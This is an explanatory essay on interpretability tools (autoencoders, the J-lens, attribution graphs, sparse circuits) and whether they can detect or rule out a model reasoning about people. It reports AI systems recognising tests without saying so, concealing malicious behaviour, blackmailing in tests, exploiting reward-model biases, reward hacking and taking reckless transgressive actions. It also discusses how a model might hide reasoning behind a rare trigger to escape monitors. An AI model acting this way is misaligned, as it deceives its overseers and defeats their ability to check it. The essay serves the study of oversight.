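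Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked more broadly for signs of test awareness, in 16 evaluations. The tool takes a lot of computation, so they sampled 50 positions in each response and counted the response as aware if the tool's description of any sampled position referred to a test. By this measure, more than 5% of responses were aware in ten of the evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. Of 50 ordinary coding sessions used for comparison, two counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The measure rose when the researchers added a pattern associated with test awareness to the model's activations, and it tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic.

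These results support a level 1 claim about groups of responses, but they don't show how confident the model was in any one of them. The tool also missed cases. In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, it detected awareness less often than the model mentioned it in writing.

Some of the positives are hard to classify. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, a description such as "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" counted as aware. A model could recognise an exam this way without considering what its examiner wants.

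### Reading words the model has not said

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) describes the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a method that doesn't need a second language model. For each word or word fragment in a model's vocabulary, the J-lens estimates how much an activation tends to make the model produce that word or fragment, immediately or later.

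To build it, the researchers took 1,000 texts and calculated how a slight change to an activation h in a given layer would affect the activations in the last layer. Averaging these effects gave a table of numbers, J, for each layer. The lens then computes

scores = softmax(W · norm(J·h))

Here norm rescales the numbers, W is the model's own table for turning last-layer activations into a score for each word, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The most probable words roughly describe the activation. The J-space is the part of an activation that a small number of these word patterns, typically no more than 25, can reproduce. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

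To test whether models use this part, the researchers replaced one word's pattern with another's. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answers 8, and "spider" appears in the lens although neither the question nor the answer contains the word. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed to 6. Over 50 such questions, the swap produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and in the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The second question for 2041 requires nine successes out of ten, for a person's beliefs or wishes.

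Another experiment shows that a model can carry information without using it. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages. The name of the language appeared in the lens whether they asked the model to name it, to name a famous author who wrote in it, or just to continue the text. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model called the passage French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A detector that reported "Spanish" would have identified the content correctly every time, but it would have been wrong about the role of that content when the model was only continuing the text.

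The lens can also miss information that a model uses. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but the lens showed no number for the width unless the researchers asked about it. Anthropic's summary of the work reports that when researchers prevented Claude from using its J-space, it still interacted normally but lost what the company calls its "higher-order cognitive functions". The lens might therefore show a model of people that guides deliberate planning but miss a habit of pleasing readers.

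The lens has also detected signs of reasoning about people. In safety tests, it showed words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" even when the model's output did not mention them explicitly. It showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" when a model seemed to recognise a test. Removing those patterns could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had concealed. This is the best evidence so far that suspecting a test can affect what a model does, and it reaches level 2 for a kind of reasoning that matters for oversight.

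Most of the evidence for both autoencoders and the J-lens comes from Anthropic's work on its own models, but outsiders can test the methods on open models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and several trained autoencoders, and Hugging Face's explanatory article *J-Space* discusses a small J-lens example on an open model.

### Reading what the model writes

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can read it. If a model writes that the grader will probably check only the final number, that is good evidence that it is reasoning about a person or a program that stands in for one. Such text is easier to understand than the evidence from any probe, and in the blackmail test it revealed suspicion more often than the autoencoder did.

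A model's written reasoning may leave out things that influence its answer. In a small experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number but told it in its background instructions that even numbers earned a reward. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When they edited the relevant activation so that "reward" became "penalty", it gave odd numbers much more often. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the set-up, and they could not reproduce it on the public version of the model.

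OpenAI reported in September 2026 that reading a model's written reasoning had become less dependable for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

### Has anyone compared people with physics directly?

No published study appears to have tested whether a tool can separate a model's reasoning about people from its reasoning about physics, though researchers have studied each on its own. Language models represent both physical facts and facts about people, and probes can recover where places are and when events happened. The J-lens can also follow a calculation. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Opus 4.5 for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 reached the top of the lens's list in turn, followed by 49.

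Tsvilodub and colleagues came closest to comparing reasoning about people with reasoning about physics. Their control stories include a group labelled "MechInf", presumably short for mechanical inference. In the strictest version of their method, a unit counted as mind-related only if it separated every kind of mental-state story from every kind of control story. With their false-belief stories, they found only marginal evidence that removing these units harmed answers to mental-state questions more than removing unresponsive units did. They also tested how removing the units affected grammar, entity tracking and analogies, but did not test physics.

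A direct test that compared a story about lost keys with a problem about falling balls would be flawed, because the two share almost no words and a detector could separate them by vocabulary alone. Another set of stories from the same study suggests a better design. Two people divide some money, and a computer glitch turns a fair offer into an insulting one, which the second player rejects. One version ends with a question about what that player believes, the other with a question about how much money he will have. The story is the same in both, but only the first question requires the model to work out what he thinks. A physics version could describe the same crowded footbridge twice, with one question about the load when everyone stands still and another about the load after the pedestrians react to the swaying.

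Even this design did not isolate reasoning about minds. Removing the units that Tsvilodub and colleagues found this way hurt the models' performance on mental-state questions more than removing unresponsive units did, but it also lowered their scores on general language tests.

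## Can any tool show that a model is not reasoning about people?

No current tool can show that a frontier model is not reasoning about people. Even a tool that explains most of a computation may fail to show this, because the reasoning about people could be in the part it doesn't explain.

The sparse autoencoder comes closest to offering a full account of a model's features. It belongs to a family of methods that *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) calls the most popular way to break activations into parts without deciding beforehand what to look for. Some researchers hoped that it would eventually list every feature in a model. An auditor with such a list could check that none of the features active in a physics run concerned people.

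### How a sparse autoencoder works

The method depends on the superposition hypothesis that a layer can represent far more features than it has numbers if only a few are active at once. Each feature is a direction, which is a fixed pattern across the layer's numbers. An activation is the sum of the active patterns, each multiplied by its strength.

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network with two parts. The encoder takes an activation h and calculates a strength for each feature j:

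z_j = max(0, w_j·h + b_j)

Here w_j and b_j work like the coefficients of a probe, and the maximum turns negative results into zero, which switches the feature off. The decoder then tries to rebuild h from a dictionary of directions d_1 to d_m and a constant c:

ĥ = z_1d_1 + z_2d_2 + … + z_md_m + c

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following quantity as small as possible on average:

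loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z_1 + z_2 + … + z_m)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases when features switch on, and λ sets by how much. Every direction has length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by using longer directions and smaller strengths.

Suppose a layer of the bridge-design model has two numbers, and the dictionary has three features: load, with direction (1, 0); material, with direction (0, 1); and the engineer's taste, with direction (0.6, 0.8). Let c = 0, λ = 0.1 and h = (3, 4.2). For the engineer's taste, the encoder has w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −0.16, so the strength is 1.8 + 3.36 − 0.16 = 5. If the other two features are off, the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The reconstruction error is 0.2² = 0.04 and the penalty is 0.5, so the loss is 0.54. The autoencoder could have rebuilt h exactly,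 with load at 3 and material at 4.2, but the loss would have been 0.72, all of it from the penalty. Training therefore favours the one-feature reconstruction.

Real dictionaries are much larger. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a dictionary of 73,728 features for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. That is 32 times as many features as the layer has numbers. To work out what a feature stands for, researchers or a language model look at the texts that activate it most. Some sparse autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features, a design called TopK.

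The bridge example also shows how an autoencoder could miss a human model. If the dictionary had left out the engineer's taste, the autoencoder would still have rebuilt (3, 4.2) from load and material with no error, and an auditor would have seen only those two physical features.

The penalty can also remove faint features. Suppose a feature contributes an amount s to the activation, at right angles to everything else. Giving it strength z adds (s − z)² + λz to the loss, which is smallest at z = s − λ/2. If s is less than λ/2, or 0.05 in the example, the loss is lowest with the feature off. TopK has a similar weakness because it keeps only the k strongest features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers who choose such designs assume a feature is seldom both faint and important. A model that adjusts its drawing very slightly to please an engineer could violate that assumption.

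### How much is left unexplained?

Researchers call the difference between h and ĥ "dark matter". They measure it in several ways, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that the published figures are not interchangeable. The most common measure is the share of the variation in the activations that the dictionary explains. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variation in a middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

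A second measure is how much worse a model performs when researchers replace its activations with the rebuilt ones. Sharkey and colleagues report that GPT-4, using activations rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million features, predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The rebuilt activations evidently left out much that GPT-4 relied on, and nobody knows how much of that concerned people.

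Larger dictionaries reduce the gap but may never close it. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that a linear formula could predict about half of the error from the original activation. This predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, as one would expect if it contained features that larger dictionaries learn. In the middle layers the paper examined closely, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size even when dictionary sizes differed by orders of magnitude. When new autoencoders were trained on each part, the one trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed its input less accurately and found features that were harder to interpret. Restoring either part still improved the model's predictions, roughly in proportion to that part's size.

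A model of people could be in either the predictable or the unpredictable part. If it were in the predictable part, a probe could presumably find it, provided somebody thought to train one. The unpredictable part is more worrying because it may not consist of simple directions, and both probes and sparse autoencoders are designed to find directions.

An autoencoder can explain nearly all of the variation in a model's internal values and still miss information about people. In some models, a few enormous values put nearly all of the variation along a single direction, which an autoencoder can rebuild almost perfectly. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that their autoencoders for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of all variation but left 33% of the variation outside the main direction unexplained. The enormous values can be much the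 same whatever the input, so information about a particular person would mostly have to be outside the main direction. Delisle and Tan then removed the main direction before training and added it back afterwards. This reduced the error in the rest of the variation by about a third in Qwen, but by less than 5% in the other models they tested.

### Would a dictionary contain rare thoughts about people?

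Nobody knows the true list of features in a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features. Some features were common and others very rare, as in real models. They trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with a dictionary sized to match the number of true features. All four explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, and the best, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were common ones.

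This is a serious problem for any claim that a model is not reasoning about people. If a model reasons about people in one physics run out of a thousand, the features involved are among those an autoencoder is least likely to learn. The exact percentages may not carry over from artificial data to language models, but the usual quality checks on real models would not reveal such a failure. Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders with important parts held at or near random values. These scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting known concepts (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on editing the model through its features (0.73 against 0.72).

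An auditor could train the autoencoder on more text involving people. Training on more relevant text helped in a similar case described by Sharkey and colleagues. Kissane and others found that autoencoders trained on ordinary text generally lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats had them. But the auditor has to know which texts will activate the human model, and might again miss one that appears only in unusual physics problems.

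A dictionary trained on physics alone would have seen hardly any examples of the reasoning about people that the auditor is trying to rule out. An auditor might still be tempted to use one, because it would probably leave less unexplained in physics runs. The same review reports that rebuilt activations lowered the performance of GPT-2 small, an early language model, by 40% when the autoencoder had learned from general text, but by only 10% when it had learned from text for the task being tested.

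### Features that fail to fire

Even when a dictionary contains the right feature, the feature may stay off when it should be on. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains one cause, called absorption. India is in Asia, so whenever a feature for India is active, a feature for Asia is redundant. The autoencoder may learn one feature for India and another for "Asia except India". Someone watching the Asia feature would then miss every text about India.

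The sparsity penalty can keep a general feature off when a more specific one applies. Suppose a model represents "a person is judging this" and "the judge is an examiner" as two directions at right angles, both with strength 1. Using two separate features would incur a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between them could rebuild the same activation with strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both versions rebuild the activation perfectly, so the loss is lower with the merged feature, and the general "a person is judging this" feature stays off whenever the judge is an examiner.

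Researchers measure absorption using a property they can easily check, such as the first letter of a word. They look for words starting with S on which the main "starts with S" feature fails but an ordinary probe succeeds, then check whether another feature has taken over its role. *A is for Absorption* (2024) found higher absorption rates in wider and sparser dictionaries for Google's Gemma models. This makes the unexplained remainder harder to deal with, because widening a dictionary reduces it but increases absorption.

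An auditor who reads every active feature can still detect the examiner, since the merged feature fires. But she has to recognise that the feature represents the examiner, and its description may mention only exam papers. Automatic alarms on a few general features, such as "person" or "belief", would be much less reliable.

### Two dictionaries for the same model

If a dictionary listed the features a model really uses, training a second one on the same data should give the same list. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) by changing only the random numbers used to start training. They paired off the features of the two dictionaries and counted a pair as shared if the directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. The two dictionaries shared only 30% of their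 features on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, and 42% on the much smaller Pythia 160M.

Many of the unshared features had clear meanings, so a single run misses features that people could have understood. Training several dictionaries and combining them would recover more of these features, but might not recover them all. Paulo and Belrose trained nine on Pythia, and on average about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the other eight. The share fell slowly as they added runs and seemed to level off above zero. If that pattern holds, an auditor could keep training dictionaries and finding new features, and never have a good reason to stop.

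Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much a model's predictions worsened without them. In the worst-affected models, the 50 most important features were even less likely to recur than the rest. Removing the main direction from the training data largely fixed this. Between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 then recurred, though the share across whole dictionaries was still between 44% and 68%. A human model that strongly affected predictions might therefore turn up in every run. But the ranking averages over ordinary text, so a feature that matters in one physics run out of a thousand would rank low.

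### Is the explained part enough?

An auditor could try to avoid these problems by explaining only the activations that the answer depends on. Suppose she replaces the activations in a bridge-design run with their reconstructions and discards the remainder. If the model still produces the same drawing, and every active feature is physical, the drawing did not depend on what she discarded.

This test would support the claim that a model is not reasoning about people better than a list of features could, but it has three weaknesses. First, the labels might be wrong, as in the example where the labels "load" and "material" hid the engineer's taste. Second, the reconstructions have to be good enough for the model to work normally, and the GPT-4 result suggests that for large models they are not. Some researchers add the remainder back as an extra "error node", but this puts everything the dictionary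 missed into a single unlabelled item. Third, the test shows what was necessary to produce the drawing, which may differ from what the model used. A model might use both the physics and its prediction of the engineer's taste, yet produce the same drawing if the prediction were removed.

### Can a computer search the whole network?

An auditor might also try to trace the computation itself by looking for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out particular tasks. In *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, the transcript of a September 2023 public debate, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued that this is difficult, citing a well-known study of how GPT-2 selects "John" or "Mary" to continue a sentence. The researchers found a circuit that recovered much of the model's performance, but Segerie objected that its description was already huge and still incomplete. The description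 also left out how the model determines that a name should come next.

Proving that a network contains no circuit of a certain kind is harder still, because it could mean ruling out every combination of parts. A network with only 100 parts has 2^100 combinations, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

A better method might avoid checking them one by one. Complexity theory, a branch of computer science, studies how fast the best possible method could be. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) applies it to circuits. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cites this paper among several works on the difficulty of explaining models.

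It can be hard to prove that a network never uses its model of people. If a and b are each 0 or 1, a network can calculate "a and b" as max(0, a + b − 1) and "not a" as 1 − a. Any logical formula can be built from these two steps, so someone could build a network whose model of people becomes active only when a complicated formula about 300 yes-or-no inputs is true. To prove that the model never becomes active, an auditor would have to show that no combination of inputs makes the formula true. The auditor couldn't try them all, because 300 inputs have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. Nobody knows a method that quickly solves every case of this problem, called the satisfiability problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

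But this is a worst case, and auditors could still succeed in many others. The construction makes it hard to prove that a model never reasons about people, whatever the input. It is easier to show that the model didn't do so in one run, because the auditor can run the network and see what was active, provided that she knows which parts to check. Somebody could build the hard networks on purpose, but ordinary training may rarely produce them. Auditors can also accept a small chance of error, so they don't need a proof.

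Fast methods exist for less demanding versions of the task. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) proposes CircuitLasso, which needs roughly four times as much computation when the number of places examined in the network doubles. However, finding a plausible circuit does not show that nothing outside it mattered.

Worst cases matter more at level 4, because a model trying to escape its overseers would have a reason to hide its model of people behind a rare trigger. The opposing team in the fourth question for 2041 would also have a reason to hide one this way.

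### Concepts that people do not have

All these methods require somebody to recognise what they find, which may be hard if the model uses concepts that people lack. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned to add numbers that wrap around, like the hours on a clock. It used Fourier transforms, a technique based on waves, and researchers understood the method only afterwards.

In the 2023 debate, Segerie doubted that anyone could find new concepts inside AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program. Researchers had found familiar ideas in it, such as whether a player can take the queen, but no new ones. His opponent, Lucius Bushnaq of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought it could be done. He argued that a program that plays well in positions it has never seen must contain something simpler and more general than a huge table of memorised answers, and he expected researchers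 to find this structure without knowing in advance what it was. Segerie replied that some chess knowledge, such as how to play certain endgames, may have no short description. Bushnaq agreed but thought these parts would be easy to understand as a store of facts.

A month later, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) reported extracting new chess concepts from AlphaZero. Four top grandmasters studied positions that illustrated the concepts and got better at solving such positions. Segerie's doubt was therefore too strong, because people can extract and learn at least some concepts they did not already have.

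The study is much stronger evidence that researchers can detect a concept in a model than that they can show one is absent. They found some new concepts, but the study doesn't show how many they missed. Checking is also unusually easy in chess, because researchers can compare a move with what the program would play. They have no similar reference for a new concept about human behaviour, although they could test whether it helps them predict what people do.

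Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the whole field depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms neural networks learn when they generalise to new cases. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. AlphaZero is evidence for it, but showing that a model is not reasoning about people requires a particularly strong form of the conjecture, in which auditors can at least classify every concept that might have affected the model's answer.

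Classifying a concept may be easier than understanding it. A researcher could test whether an unfamiliar feature concerns people by changing a fact about the engineer, keeping the physical problem the same, and seeing whether the feature responds. She wouldn't need to know what the feature means, but she would need to change the right fact. At level 4 the model might know more about human behaviour than any psychologist, and the feature might respond to a pattern in people's choices that nobody has noticed, so nobody would think to vary it. A model under pressure from a monitor may also change how it represents things, so that a test that once worked no longer does.

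### Could developers leave people out from the start?

Developers could try to prevent a model from learning to represent people, rather than search for such representations after training. AlphaZero shows that this is possible in a narrow field. According to Schut and colleagues, it mastered chess by playing against itself without human supervision. An auditor can cite this training as evidence that AlphaZero wasn't thinking about people, without having to explain its activations.

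For physics, the closest equivalent would be a model trained only on simulations. Real measurements are riskier because people decide when and where to take them. If a laboratory's staff switch off the instruments at weekends, a model that learns to predict the data will learn something about their habits. A simulation can leave such traces out, but a model trained on nothing else cannot read a problem written in English. Developers would have to give it problems as equations or diagrams and interpret its answers themselves.

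The other approach is to start with human writing and filter out the parts about people. The filter would have to be extremely accurate. Suppose a collection contains a trillion words, and 1% of them are in passages about people's beliefs or behaviour. A filter that removed 99.9% of these passages would still leave 10 million words, about the length of a hundred novels.

Even a perfect filter for text about people would leave some evidence of how people think, because writing about physics is still human behaviour. A textbook author chooses examples that students will find familiar and repeats points they tend to misunderstand. A language model learns by predicting the next word, so it does better if it learns what such authors do and why. Filtering by subject can greatly reduce what a model knows about people, but a model trained on any human text will probably still learn something about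 them.

Checking that the knowledge has gone is difficult too. A filtered model that fails a test about people's beliefs may lack the knowledge, or it may just be unable to interpret the question. A stricter check is to train the model briefly on some of the removed material. If it learns much faster than a model that never had the knowledge, it probably still had some of it. That comparison requires a model known to be free of the knowledge, which is what the developers are trying to produce. They could instead train a series of small models with known amounts of the removed text left in, and find the smallest amount that the check detects. This would show how sensitive the check is, at least for small models.

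Even a model that starts with no knowledge of people could acquire it later. Developers may train it further on human feedback, and users may describe themselves in their prompts. Someone would still have to monitor it, as Hubinger's STEM AI proposal assumed. But monitoring would be easier than for an ordinary language model, because any model of people that appeared in it would itself be a warning.

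This route may suit Garrabrant's purpose better than inspection, since he wanted a system that never thinks about people and did not need one that could chat. As things stand, it would not satisfy the third question for 2041, which concerns a frontier model, because today's frontier models learn from human writing.

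## Do the methods keep up with the largest models?

Developers can now run interpretability tools on their most capable models before releasing them. But researchers still explain only a small part of what these models do, and there is little evidence that this part is growing.

### From one layer to frontier models

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a single-layer language model. They used it to split the layer's 512 neurons into several thousand features, many of which had clear meanings. The model was far too small to be useful, so nobody knew whether the method would work on a large one.

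That year, Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind studied how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, picks the letter of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. They found the parts that carry the letter to the output, and concluded that these parts respond roughly to an option's place in the list. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random labels, this explained the parts' behaviour only partly. They had found a circuit despite Chinchilla's size, but their explanation did not extend far beyond the original test.

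In 2024, Anthropic built dictionaries of up to 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI built one of 16 million for GPT-4. These dictionaries left much of the models' activations unexplained. They also listed what a model represents without showing how it combines those features into an answer. Anthropic tried to show this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, with the attribution graphs it published in March 2025.

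By 2026, researchers were studying some of the most capable models available. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their natural language autoencoders to Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens on Opus 4.5. Anthropic hasn't published the sizes of these models, so outsiders can't say exactly how far the methods have scaled.

### How an attribution graph works

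An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps that lead from a prompt to a model's next word. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The researchers wanted to know whether the model first works out that the state is Texas or has memorised the answer.

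Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a block called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes the information at each position. The first step is to train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can take the MLP's place. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to the MLP output in their own layer and every later one. The predicted output in layer n is

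ŷ_n = D_(1→n)a_1 + D_(2→n)a_2 + … + D_(n→n)a_n

Here a_k lists the strengths of the features in layer k, and the table D_(k→n) converts them into a contribution to layer n. The training resembles that of a sparse autoencoder.

The second step is to replace every MLP with the transcoder's predictions. Ameisen and colleagues tried this on a small research model with 18 layers. With their largest transcoder, the altered model's most likely next word matched the original's in 50% of test cases. The test cases excluded words that the original predicted wrongly or with high confidence.

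A match half of the time is not good enough for tracing an answer, so the third step corrects the altered model for one prompt. The researchers add back whatever the transcoder missed, as unlabelled "error nodes", and fix the attention patterns at their values in the original model. These corrections force the output to match the original exactly.

The fourth step is to calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one. With attention fixed, each contribution equals the strength of the earlier feature times a connection weight, and the contributions add up. For example, if the "Texas" feature has strength 3 and its connection to the "say Austin" feature has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 1.5. If "say a capital" contributes 0.8 and an error node contributes 0.2, the total is 2.5, and "Texas" accounts for 60% of it.

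Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. The fifth step removes the less influential ones. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections may remain, so researchers group related features by hand.

The last step is to test the resulting account on the original model. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model uses the state as an intermediate step, though the graph also showed a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin".

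Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a public version of the software, so outsiders can now make these graphs for popular open models.

### How often do the graphs explain an answer?

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure is a rough judgement about prompts they chose themselves, not a measured success rate. Even when the graphs did give insight, they thought they had found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

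One of the method's most common problems is that it can't show why the model attends to one word rather than another, because it fixes the attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in which year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as the options. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the right option but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Lieberum and colleagues had studied this kind of question in Chinchilla two years earlier by looking directly at attention.

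The error nodes can also hide most of a computation. When Ameisen and colleagues disguised a harmful request with scrambled spelling and capital letters, the model refused it, but they could not trace where the refusal came from because nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes. Error nodes could also hide reasoning about people in an unusual physics problem.

The graphs also leave out inactive features, even though a model may give an answer because something has switched a feature off. The graphs predict an intervention's effects reasonably well a few layers later, but much less well after many layers.

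One case comes close to showing whether a model reasons about its judges. Anthropic had trained a model to exploit the known biases of reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these biases that was active in all 100 short chats they tested. When they removed the chat format from the same texts, it was active in only one. The model often followed a poem with a verse about the poem. Suppressing the bias-related features cut the probability of starting such a verse from about 48% to 12%. This is good evidence that the model used its representation of its judge, although that judge was a program rather than a person.

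The same model recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for soup, another answer that the reward models supposedly scored highly. Most of the influence bypassed the bias features, because training had apparently given the model a direct tendency to suggest chocolate, but suppressing the features still changed its answer to "vegetables". A monitor on the bias features would have triggered in every chat, however much or little they affected the answer. An auditor would have to measure their influence in each run, and a graph can do this only for the part of the computation that it explains.

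### What developers find before release

When developers release a new model, they publish a system card describing its abilities and the safety tests they ran. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported experimenting with activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features as practical tools for investigating the model. Attribution graphs had appeared in a research paper less than a year earlier.

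In April, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer of Claude Mythos Preview, about two thirds of the way through the network. *White-Box Interpretability*, a page of independent notes on the model's card, lists some of the autoencoder's features, including "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Both concepts involve other people's beliefs. *Section 4b*, from the same notes, describes an automated pipeline that sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and flagged those in which features for concepts such as deception or reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) were unusually active. The pipeline then grouped the flagged transcripts and filtered them for worrying behaviour.

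The pipeline flagged activations at the 99th percentile, so it would have picked out the strongest examples whether deception was common or almost absent. This is a sensible way to find cases for people to read, but it can't measure how often the model deceives anyone. The pipeline would also miss anything the dictionary had no feature for, or that appeared mainly in other layers.

Similar analyses have since become routine. Anthropic repeated them for Opus 4.7 later in April and suppressed that model's internal representation of being tested. In June, the card for Mythos 5 reported that the model sometimes took reckless actions to achieve a user's goal. Evidence from the model's internals indicated that it represented these actions as transgressive while taking them.

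Internal evidence can also correct a misleading impression from a model's written output. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 did better than its predecessor on a measure of how much models write about being tested. But further analysis suggested that Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. Mowshowitz predicted that later versions would recognise tests more often and mention them less. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' blackmail test, by contrast, the written output revealed more suspicion than the internal evidence did. Each method catches cases that the other misses, so neither can put an upper limit on how often a model suspects a test.

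### Which costs have fallen?

Whether the methods keep up depends on how much computing power it takes to fit a tool, how much human time each explanation takes, and how much of the model's behaviour remains unexplained.

The first is manageable, though it grows faster than the model. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours to train on one H100, a powerful AI chip. For Gemma 2 9B, with 5 million features, they estimated about 3,844 hours. The second model is 4.5 times as large, but its transcoder takes about 18 times as long to train because it also has more features and trains on more text. A large developer can still easily afford thousands of chip-hours.

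Some newer tools need much less data. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku learned from about 16 billion words and word fragments, while the J-lens needed only 1,000 texts. However, the J-lens does not trace how one feature leads to another.

The human time for each explanation has probably fallen much less. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reported that people needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of tens of words. If that means three hours for 30 words, and the time grows in proportion to length, explaining a run with 10,000 words of reasoning would take 1,000 hours, or about half a working year. The third question for 2041 involves 3,000 such runs with planted reasoning about people, plus the comparison runs, so auditors could not work this way without automating much of it.

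Larger dictionaries can even increase the work of interpreting a model. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature that was active for all of them. The features they found became more specific as the transcoder grew. A larger transcoder captures more of the computation, but someone has to recognise that many narrow features have the same role.

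The share of behaviour explained is the hardest figure to track over time, because each method measures it differently. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and the natural language autoencoders of 2026 recovered similar shares of the variation in a layer, but they were built for different models and work differently, so the similarity does not show whether the methods have improved. The estimate of a quarter for attribution graphs uses a third measure, and nobody seems to have repeated it on a newer model.

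### Could developers build models that are easier to understand?

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the network itself simpler. They trained small models on Python code and, after every training step, kept only the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero. In the most extreme models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then had only a few connections, which made it harder for the model to spread one concept across many units.

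The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do it well when they held everything else at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the model did depend on it.

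One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, determines whether quoted text closes with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects the opening mark, another records which kind it is, and a later attention step copies that information to the end of the text.

A second circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. The researchers realised that a long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The explanation correctly predicted a failure that nobody had looked for, which is unusually strong support for it.

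*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) went further and tested whether single weights have a meaning. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models did. That fraction was far larger than in the ordinary models tested, which included the small pretrained model Pythia-70m.

Circuits like these support an absence claim much better than a list of features does. An auditor who understands every node in a bridge-design circuit, and knows that the circuit is enough to produce the drawing, has little reason to worry that the model is also reasoning about people. But Gao and colleagues chose three tasks that looked simple, and each explanation still took a researcher about a day. Their circuits also reproduce performance across a set of examples only to a chosen accuracy, so they might leave out a rare influence.

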